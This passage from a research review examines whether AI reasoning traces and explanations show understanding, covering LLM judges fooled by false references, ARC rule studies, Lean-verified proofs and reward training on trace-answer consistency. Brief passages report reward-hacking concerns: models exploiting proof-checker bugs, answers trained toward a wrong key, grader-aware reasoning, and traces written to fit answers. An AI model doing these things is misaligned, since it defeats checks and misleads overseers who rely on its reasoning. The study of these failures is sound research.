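Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges false references, telling them that the wrong answers in 82 traces were correct. The share of traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a judge without a reference had found the exact step where the trace first went wrong. In 98 of those cases, the same judge passed the trace when given the false reference. Stronger judges were also affected. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of these traces without a reference and 19% with the false one.

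The researchers also tested the opposite case, presenting a wrong answer as the correct one for 50 sound traces. The share of traces the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the working that was correct according to the reference labels.

Yeadon and colleagues point out that a judge can reasonably trust a reliable reference, but 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. A judge that mostly compares answers will also report that right answers have sound traces, whether or not they do. An evaluator who wants to test this should hide the reference from the judge, but shouldn't expect too much even then. Without the reference, the judges flagged 52% of the right answers that had an error in the trace and 35% of those that didn't.

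### Correct and incorrect traces in training

If models reached right answers because their traces were sound, training them on incorrect traces should make their answers less accurate. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, using models that had already learned ordinary language. The models answered questions about a passage of text. Each trace had two parts, the type of question and a quotation of the relevant facts, so a program could check both.

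Bhambri and colleagues trained some models on traces that quoted a fact relevant to the question and others on traces that quoted an irrelevant fact, always followed by the right answer. In one example, the model is given a list of Morus Hasratyan's jobs and has to say where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The right answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A Llama model trained on the irrelevant traces quoted a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered with the museum.

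The table shows the percentage of right answers after each kind of training. CoTemp contains questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains short reasoning exercises.

| Questions | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
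| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on correct traces gave higher accuracy than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and lower accuracy in three. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the correctness of a trace isn't reliably linked to the correctness of the answer. However, apart from Qwen on MARCO, neither kind of trace raised accuracy by more than about four points over training without traces. If a model can find the answer without a trace, the trace's content matters little. The iGSM results suggest the content would matter more on problems that need a long chain of steps.

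Bhambri and colleagues also report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. That figure could be low because the models rarely wrote a correct trace, rather than because correct traces usually led to wrong answers. On bAbI, even models trained on correct traces quoted the right facts only about 25% of the time, while answering 94% of the questions correctly. Their statistical test found no significant relation between trace and answer, but this is also weak evidence, because the test covered only the models trained on incorrect traces, which are the least likely to show a relation.

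Given these results, it is risky to infer that a trace is sound because its answer is correct, at least for small models. In the Hasratyan case, checking whether the trace supports the answer would expose the problem, since nobody who read about the Royal Air Force college would answer with the museum.

### Proofs that a computer can check

When the output is a machine-checked proof, the grader checks the argument itself. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software usually does this checking. In Lean, the best-known system for this, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof.

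Checking the reasoning in Lean rules out lucky steps like the one with the owls. A Lean proof can use the number of cells in place of the number of organs only if it also proves that the two are equal. Two errors can't cancel each other out either, because Lean's kernel rejects the first one.

The method now works at a very large scale. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community checked the code by computer in a day, which no one could have done by hand.

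The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof met four criteria from a blog post of the previous week, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It came from Mathlib, Lean's standard library, where experts had already vetted it. The code has to compile, which dozens of people confirmed. It has to prove that exact statement, which two independent tools confirmed. The proof also has to be valid, and several separately written checkers accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the possibility that the code proved the theorem by assuming it.

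The separate checkers guard against bugs in the kernel. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, has not seen a model try this without being asked to.

A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement is the right one. Suppose a model leaves lunch out of the apple problem and writes the statement 23 + 6 = 29. Lean will accept a proof of it, because the sum is correct and the kernel has no access to the story about the cafeteria. Something similar can happen in research. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to a passage from Xena quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), about 38 of 290 results with code don't state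 the paper's main theorem in Lean. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume that the code proved the whole result. So an evaluator still has to check whether the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper.

The checker also doesn't show how anyone found the proof. The model usually writes a chain of thought before the code, but the kernel doesn't read it. The chain of thought could be full of errors and abandoned attempts, or have little to do with the proof, without affecting the result. The number of failed attempts doesn't affect it either. Torres relays a contrast that *Quanta Magazine* drew between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt. Lean would accept a valid proof from either. Our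 information about who did what on the Riemann hypothesis comes from Alpöge's own account, as summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). According to that account, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

A checked proof of an open problem answers most of the argument from lucky answers, because a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, and a guess has almost no chance of passing the kernel's checks. But for a theorem with a published proof, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which is on Hales's list of formalized results, the model may have learned the main ideas from human papers and translated them into code. That is a considerable achievement, but not the same as finding a new proof.

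A valid proof doesn't have to explain anything either. In Lean, the proof that 23 − 20 + 6 = 9 can be a single word, because the checker does the arithmetic itself. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the mathematics company Axiom has its system write the Lean proof, a separate checker verify every step, and human mathematicians then write the explanation.

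## Whether a sound explanation shows grasp of the concept

A model's explanation can match its answer and contain no false step, yet still rest on the wrong idea. The physics students who thought that a car and a truck push equally hard because their speed is constant had misused a law, so a teacher could show them the mistake. But when an explanation based on the wrong idea fits every example in the question, there is no mistake to point to.

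### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Good examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

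Solving one puzzle about counting doesn't show that a solver can count, because it may have used another strategy that happened to work. So for *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) wrote ten simple puzzles for each of 16 concepts, with three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects with the same shape, and in another it keeps the lines that point the same way. A solver that gets most of the puzzles for a concept right probably has that concept.

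In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (October 2025, since revised), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave all 480 test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked for the output grid and a rule in plain words. The models gave the rule in their answers, not in their chains of thought, so the study is about explanations given after reasoning. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from Moskvichev and colleagues' study, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures and described their solution whenever they got one right.

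Beger and colleagues graded each rule by hand. They called a rule *correct-intended* if it captured the idea the designers intended, *correct-unintended* if it worked on all the examples but relied on some other pattern, and *incorrect* if it failed on the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver must output the colour in the middle of a row. One person wrote exactly that, and o3 gave the same rule in programming terms. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the colour codes that appear least often, or the only one if there is just one. This worked on every example and gave the right output. Gemini's rule was very similar.

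Some invented rows show how the two rules can agree:

| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 2 5 8 8 | 5 | 5, the only code that appears once |
| 3 5 8 | 5 | 5, the second smallest of three |
| 8 3 5 | 3 | 5, the second smallest of three |

An evaluator who saw only the first two rows would find that Claude's rule fit the examples, its answer was right, and the answer followed from the rule. The response would pass tests of match and support, even though the rule has nothing to do with being in the middle.

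### How often a right answer came with the wrong idea

Beger and colleagues found that the output grid followed the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, and in 98% for o3 with text inputs. They take this as evidence that the rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles. But a model could find the grid in its hidden reasoning and then write a rule that fits it, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

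The next table covers text inputs, with medium reasoning effort and access to Python. The last four columns are percentages of the right grids.

| | Right grids (% of all) | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
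| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids it got right, compared with about 7% for people. Unintended rules account for most of the difference.

The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, since only 9% of the rules the team could classify were unintended or incorrect. The people also saw pictures, so colour codes could not mislead them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the number version. They reply that they are disputing others' claims that high scores on that version show models reason with humanlike abstractions. Even when o3 received pictures and could use Python to process them, 30% of its correct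 grids lacked the intended rule.

An unintended rule also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, and the rule got the same grade all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Across its four text settings, o3 gave the intended rule at least once for 86% of the test grids, compared with about 57% in the single run shown in the table. Some of the variation may come from the grading, since four people who independently graded 192 rules agreed with each other 85% of the time.

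Their figures also make it possible to work out how often each kind of rule came with a right grid:

| Rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 96% | 95% | 77% |
| Unintended | 55% | 54% | 36% |
| Incorrect | 35% | 16% | 24% |

This is probably the best evidence in the study that the idea behind an explanation matters. An unintended rule fits every example in the puzzle, but when o3 and Gemini gave one, they got the next grid right only about half the time. Their grids nearly always followed the rules they gave, so most of those failures presumably came from the rule itself. Difficulty could explain part of the difference, if models give unintended rules more often on harder puzzles.

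Grading the rules also changes the ranking. o3's share of correct grids was about 21 percentage points higher than Claude's, but both models stated the intended rule on about 57% of the tests.

### The right idea with the wrong grid

When the tests were shown as pictures, o3 gave the intended rule on 40.0% of them but the right grid on 29.2%. Claude gave the intended rule on 14.4% and the right grid on 6.9%, while Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found visual errors like these in about half of o3's outputs and three-quarters of Gemini's.

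An accuracy score would therefore underestimate how often these models had the right idea. But when o3 stated the intended rule, it produced the right grid only about half the time, and 30% of its right grids came with some other rule. It got both right on about 20% of the tests.

### Ten tests of the same rule

ConceptARC has only three test grids per puzzle, and newer models may have trained on it because it has been public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that creates new puzzles by combining a scene, a way of selecting objects in it, and an operation such as recolouring or moving them. Their ConceptARC-100 has 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids.

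The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. Each puzzle had ten, and the model solved at least one on 93% of puzzles but all ten on only 23%. If its correct answers had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of puzzles, so it seems to have had a reliable rule for some of them. On most puzzles, though, an evaluator who saw only one correct grid would have been too confident that the model had such a rule.

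Failing one grid out of ten doesn't prove that the model had the wrong rule. A single wrong cell makes a grid wrong, and a model that applies the right rule correctly to 95% of grids would get all ten right on only 60% of puzzles. Some puzzles may also be ambiguous, although Mondorf and colleagues checked them all by hand, and the models between them solved all ten grids on 69% of them. The number of examples also matters. A small model that they trained only on these puzzles solved all ten grids on 2% of them when it had three examples of each, and on 58% when it had 24.

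Mondorf and colleagues also looked for concepts inside Qwen3.5-27B. They recorded its internal activity at the end of the third example, then compared one puzzle with two others, only one of which used the same operation. At the layer with the strongest effect, the puzzle with the same operation produced the more similar activity 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. When they compared puzzles by concept instead, the figure was 65%. The result for operations hardly changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike.

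So the model does some abstract grouping of its own. It represents moving an object similarly in puzzles with different scenes and rules, but it groups puzzles less strongly by the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside". This is encouraging for someone who thinks understanding consists in having an internal model of the subject. But Mondorf and colleagues point out that the link between these groupings and the model's behaviour is only correlational, and they have not shown that the model uses the groupings to solve puzzles. The same model got at least one test grid wrong on more than three-quarters of the puzzles.

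### Defining a concept and using it

Grid puzzles cover only some of the concepts people care about. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that they omit reasoning about things nobody can see, which depends heavily on language.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested verbal concepts in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. Their premise is that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define haikus wrongly and write them incorrectly, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person understands haikus.

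They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept gives each possible example x the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S that no person can answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. That is, for any human interpretation f,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A model has *potemkin understanding* if it correctly answers every question in the set used to test a concept but still misunderstands the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, an exam that reliably tests people's understanding may not reliably test a model's.

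Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at producing an example and at editing one. They were wrong about whether an example was valid about 27% of the time (the reported failure rate is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing). In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

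The researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. They argue from examples that nobody who understood the concept would make such mistakes, which is convincing for the rhyme but harder to judge for a question about game theory. They also asked models to produce an example and then, in a separate query, to judge it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was almost as consistent but failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the edits, so being consistent about a concept evidently didn't guarantee being able to use it.

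*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to ARC and to newer models. For each of 400 public puzzles, the model had to write a program for the rule, judge five pairs of grids, create a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to a possible input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five tasks on only 38% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

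Passing all five tasks is a demanding standard. A model that had a 90% chance of passing each one independently would pass all five only 59% of the time. Most of the models also ran on low reasoning effort, and there is no human score for comparison. Even so, the test showed a difference between Gemini and Claude that the usual score misses. They solved similar numbers of puzzles, but Gemini passed all five tasks 21 percentage points more often.

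*PotARCin* also reports that models frequently contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program passed the puzzle's examples but its response on another task was wrong, the response agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This suggests that most of the errors didn't come from consistently applying a slightly different rule. The figure doesn't show that contradictions are frequent, because a wrong response will almost always contradict a correct program. Each task also ran in a separate conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have settled on a different one.

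Repeating the tasks revealed more failures. The researchers took 20 of the less trivial puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tested each ten more times, mostly with new grids. The model failed at least once on 15 of them.

### Newer models

The models in the two 2025 studies are well out of date. When ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC competitions, reported its 2025 results, the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores for November 2026:

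| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

ARC-AGI-1 is the original set, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Scores on the games depend on the setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's system also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

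These scores measure results and don't show which rules the models used. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the numbers that encode colours with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle's intended rule unchanged. GPT-5.2's score fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 22–23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the numbers. Unfamiliar symbols might also just be harder to read. The model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without any numerical order to exploit. Repeating the experiment on the models that now score 98.5% would be useful.

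### The human concept or any rule that works

Beger and colleagues don't consider unintended rules wrong, and they accept that non-human patterns can be valuable, for example in research on proteins. But they think models need human concepts to generalise as people do and to explain themselves to people.

One could reply that this asks for too much. Millière and Rathkopf's charge of mechanistic chauvinism seems to apply to an evaluator who rejects a rule only because a person wouldn't have thought of it. A few examples always fit many rules, and when a model receives rows of numbers, there is some reason to treat their order as relevant.

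One of the unintended rules shows why this is hard to settle in general. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini removed a magenta cell if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues grade this rule as a substitute for the concept of containment, but a mathematician might define "outside" in much the same way. Although the rule would fail on a thick magenta block, whose inner cells touch no black, the idea behind it is quite general.

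Claude's rule for another puzzle is much worse. The task was to find the bottom shape in a stack, and Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This tends to work because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one. The rule would have given the right answer on every test grid for that puzzle, so testing more grids of the same kind might never have exposed the flaw. But if a hollow square covered only a corner of a solid one, the rule would pick the wrong shape.

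An evaluator would be unlikely to try that grid without reading Claude's rule. The explanation shows no grasp of the concept, but it is useful because the evaluator can use it to predict where the model will fail. If the model fails on the new grid in the way the rule implies, it probably used the rule. If it gets the grid right, its grasp of the concept may go beyond the rule it wrote.

If understanding means reliable performance, any rule that survives such tests should count, however odd it looks. GPT-6 Astra kept its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games in its own algebraic shorthand, which few people would write. With its hidden reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It would be strange to deny that it understood the games because of its notation. This standard is still hard to meet, and most of the unintended rules from 2025 look unlikely to meet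 it, since about half of them failed on the very next grid.

If understanding means grasping the reasons for an answer, a rule that gives right answers isn't enough to show it. In the middle-colour puzzle, 5 is right because of its position in the row, which Claude's rule doesn't mention. Even if every row tested were in ascending order, so that the rule always worked, it would still leave out that reason.

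## What training does to the match

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward for the right answer and none for the chain of thought. The model then gets the same reward for a correct answer even if its reasoning contradicts it, so mismatches can become more common. Some researchers now also reward the chain of thought for matching the answer. This reduces mismatches, but it may make a match weaker evidence of understanding.

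### One training update

Most of these studies use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several responses to one question, and each gets a reward r of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, show how GRPO turns this into an "advantage":

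advantage = (r − r̄) ÷ √(r̄ × (1 − r̄))

where r̄ is the average reward in the group. The software then makes every token of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It treats the trace and the answer alike.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the problem whose correct answer is 10, and four of them give the right answer. Each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. One of the right attempts derives X = −11 but then boxes 10. It gets the same +1 as the three that derived 10 properly, so the update makes its faulty derivation more likely. One of the wrong attempts derives 10 properly but then boxes −11, so the update makes every step of its sound derivation less likely.

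The three sound responses with matching answers train the model in the opposite direction, which limits the harm here. The harm can be greater on hard problems. If only one response in eight is right and that response is the mismatch, its advantage is 2.65 and no other response offsets it. Had the grader counted it as wrong, all eight rewards would have been equal and the question would have had no effect on the model. Shen and colleagues give such lopsided groups less weight, which raised accuracy in their maths models but doesn't check whether the trace and the answer agree.

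A trace and its answer should often receive different credit. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) describes training in which a model wrote four traces per question and four answers per trace. In about a quarter of the trace-answer pairs, the trace and the answer had advantages of opposite sign.

Still, rewarding only the final answer doesn't have to loosen the match. A model gets more reward by departing from its trace only if it has another way to reach the answer that is right more often when the two disagree. A model that can see the answer in a picture may have one. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a task where the model has no such alternative. The model gets the links of two chains, such as A→B→C and D→E→F, and has to name the end of the chain that starts at A. It can't do this in one step, so it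 has to follow the links in its text. With suitable training data, a reward for the final answer alone can lead it to do so.

### Higher accuracy with more mismatches

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles images and text, on problems with pictures. Accuracy on five benchmarks rose by almost five points, but nearly all of the gain came from correct answers that didn't match the model's chain of thought.

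When only consistent answers were counted, accuracy rose to 51.2% within the first 20 to 30 steps of training, then fell to 47.4% by step 140.

The overall mismatch rate rose from 5% to 19% during training. Most of the new mismatches came with wrong answers, which earned no reward. By the end, about 28% of wrong answers had a mismatch, compared with 12% of right ones. So training did more than increase the number of mismatched answers that happened to be right. The model may have learned to choose its answers with less regard for its traces.

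Jia and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the reward, but another of their experiments suggests that the choice of training problems matters just as much. When they trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems without pictures, accuracy on the five picture benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0% and the mismatch rate fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. The reward still depended on the answer and not on the trace. At most 0.4% of the responses sampled during this training were inconsistent, compared with 6% to 11% during training on picture problems, so there were hardly any mismatches to reinforce.

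Huang and colleagues found a smaller effect on MMVU, where judged consistency fell by 2.6 points after reinforcement learning while the shuffling score rose. In the sample of 50 responses that people read, consistent ones fell from 43 to 41, which could easily be chance. Consistency fell a little more on a set of picture-based maths problems, from 85.2% to 81.3%.

These two scores can move in opposite directions when the model copies the letter at the end of its trace, and also when it ignores the trace and answers from the video, which it can still see during the shuffle test. In the second case, it would pick the same content wherever the option moved, but a judge would find a mismatch whenever the trace had reached another conclusion. A better shuffling score can therefore mean that the answer depends less on the trace.

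### Rewarding the match

Jia and colleagues tried to reduce mismatches by having a judge model rank the responses that reached the right answer. Each response's score is the share of the other correct responses ranked below it, with ties counting half. The extra reward is this score minus the group's average. If A ranks first, B and C tie, and D comes last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding the usual reward of 1 for a right answer gives totals of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. If the response that derives −11 and boxes 10 came last, it would get a smaller reward than the other correct responses but a larger one than a wrong response.

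The table compares this with the alternatives they tried, in per cent.

| Reward in training | Accuracy | Right and consistent | Right but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0 | 47.3 | 1.7 |
| Answer only | 53.6 | 47.4 | 6.2 |
| Answer, plus a score for each step | 49.1 | 46.8 | 2.3 |
| Answer, plus a judge's score for each response | 53.8 | 52.3 | 1.5 |
| Answer, plus a judge's ranking | 55.9 | 54.7 | 1.2 |

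Ranking did best, but the judge also penalised mistakes and gaps in the reasoning, so this reward covers more than the match. Scoring each step hardly raised accuracy here, but it looked better in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which tested small text models on 45 maths questions. There, the share of logically well-formed traces peaked at 60%, when 90% of the reward depended on the steps.

Huang and colleagues' method, ACRE, builds the shuffle test into training. The model answers, then answers again from the same trace with the options in a new order. It earns a bonus of 1 if both answers are right, 0.9 if only one is, and 0.3 if it gives the same wrong answer twice. A good trace followed by the wrong letter can now earn 0.9 if the model chooses correctly the second time.

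Compared with ordinary GRPO, ACRE raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two maths ones. On MMVU, the shuffling score that ACRE trains for rose from 49.8% to 74.6%, but judged consistency rose only from 79.7% to 82.8%, and the higher figure is roughly its level before reinforcement learning. ACRE also gives a bonus for repeating a wrong answer, which rewards agreement regardless of correctness. Accuracy on MMVU was 64.3% without this bonus, 65.6% with a bonus of 0.3 and 62.9% with 0.5.

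In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model to watch videos of everyday activities and choose what the person should do next. In one trace, a model trained with ordinary GRPO suggested moving a golf ball to the tee, but it then answered "hit ball with club". A judge found 57.9% of that model's responses consistent. Without a comparable figure from before training, we can't tell how much of the inconsistency the training caused.

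Their remedy uses a second copy of the model that changes slowly during training. For each response with a right answer, the copy reads the video, the question and the trace, and they calculate

p = average probability the copy gives to each token of the answer

A high p means the copy would probably give the same answer after reading that trace. A response earns a bonus if its p is no more than 0.01 below the group's average. If three correct responses have p values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.7 and the first two get the bonus. The copy might sometimes predict the answer from the video alone, but comparing responses to the same question partly corrects for that.

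Consistency rose to 82.4%, and accuracy on the hardest set of questions rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. But Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from a reference model. Removing the penalty without adding a bonus raised consistency to 70.0% and accuracy to 51.3%, so the bonus accounts for about half of the gain in consistency and less than a third of the gain in accuracy. In another version, the copy wrote its own answer from the trace, and the model received a bonus if that answer was right. This version was the most consistent, at 86.4%, but its accuracy was only 49.4%, lower than the 51.3% from removing the penalty alone.

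### Text models and frontier models

These three studies mainly concern 7-billion-parameter models that answer questions about images or videos. The evidence from text models is mixed. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. They measured how much the answer depended on the trace by cutting the trace short at many points and checking how much the answer's probability changed. They called a trace sufficient if another model reached the same result from it after the answer was removed, both with and without seeing the question.

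Dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer without any trace did about as well, so the traces had probably been unnecessary. Han and colleagues also found that two small text models scored lower on their RFEval test after reinforcement learning.

Other studies of text models found some improvement. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) reports that rewarding right answers during training made traces on school maths problems more coherent, but warns that a coherent trace may still be invalid. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested mainly whether traces revealed the influence of hints planted in the prompt. Traces became more revealing during the first 300 steps of training, then mostly levelled off, and the size of the gain depended on the training data. Answers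 didn't attend more to the trace when traces were more revealing, and the correlation was often negative, although attention inside a network is only a rough guide to what the answer depends on.

For frontier models, most of the evidence comes from the developers. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that the answer to a problem was 24 but kept writing 48, which Anthropic links to a wrong answer key. The key gave 48, so training rewarded that answer. Anthropic's researchers traced the answer to internal activity that favoured "48" while the model was still reading the problem. This is a clear example of training making a model's answer differ from its sound reasoning, though the mismatch depended on a faulty key.

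In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that such struggles occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. Some had nothing to do with wrong answer keys, and the model usually recovered. The 0.01% estimate counts only visible struggles, so it isn't comparable with the 19% mismatch rate in Jia and colleagues' study. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says the written reasoning reflects well what the model then does, but also reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded.

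### Why a rewarded match is weaker evidence

A model can earn a reward for matching its answer to its trace by reasoning better, so that the trace leads to the right answer more often. It can also earn the reward without reasoning better, by copying the trace's conclusion more carefully or by settling on an answer first and writing a trace that ends there.

Suppose that before training, models that understand a kind of problem produce a match 98% of the time, and models that don't understand it do so 80% of the time. A match then raises an evaluator's confidence that a model understands the problem from 50% to 55%. If a reward for matching raises those rates to 99% and 97%, a match raises the evaluator's confidence from 50% to only 50.5%. The model may well have improved, but the evaluator would need other evidence to tell.

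The consistency rewards also raised accuracy, which counts against the most pessimistic view, that models only learned to write traces that fit their answers. But copying answers from traces more carefully could raise accuracy too. Huang and colleagues report that on MMVU, 18.4% of Video-R1-7B's responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a right answer. If those figures are accurate, the model could gain about 16 percentage points just by following its traces. ACRE's gain over ordinary GRPO on the same benchmark was smaller, at 4.8 points.

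Consistency sometimes improved without any gain in accuracy. On open-ended questions, Jia and colleagues' ranking reward cut the mismatch rate from 14.7% to 2.75%, but accuracy was 44.7% with or without the ranking.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one for its answer only and the other also for a trace that matches its answer. A program should be able to check every step in solving these problems. Such checks, which Nwadike and colleagues recommend over judgements of plausibility, are especially useful here because a model may have learned to write what a judge likes. The researcher would then give both copies new problems and check their traces. In a separate test, the researcher would change an early step, rewrite the rest of the trace to follow from it, and see whether the answer changes too.

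| What the matching reward did | Valid traces | Answers that follow the altered trace |
|---|---|---|
| Improved the reasoning | More | Could go either way |
| Made the model copy conclusions more carefully | About the same | More |
| Made the model write traces to fit its answers | About the same or fewer | About the same or fewer |

If someone alters a step in the chain of thought, a model that reasons better might follow the altered trace more closely, or it might notice the error and correct it. Checking the steps therefore matters most.

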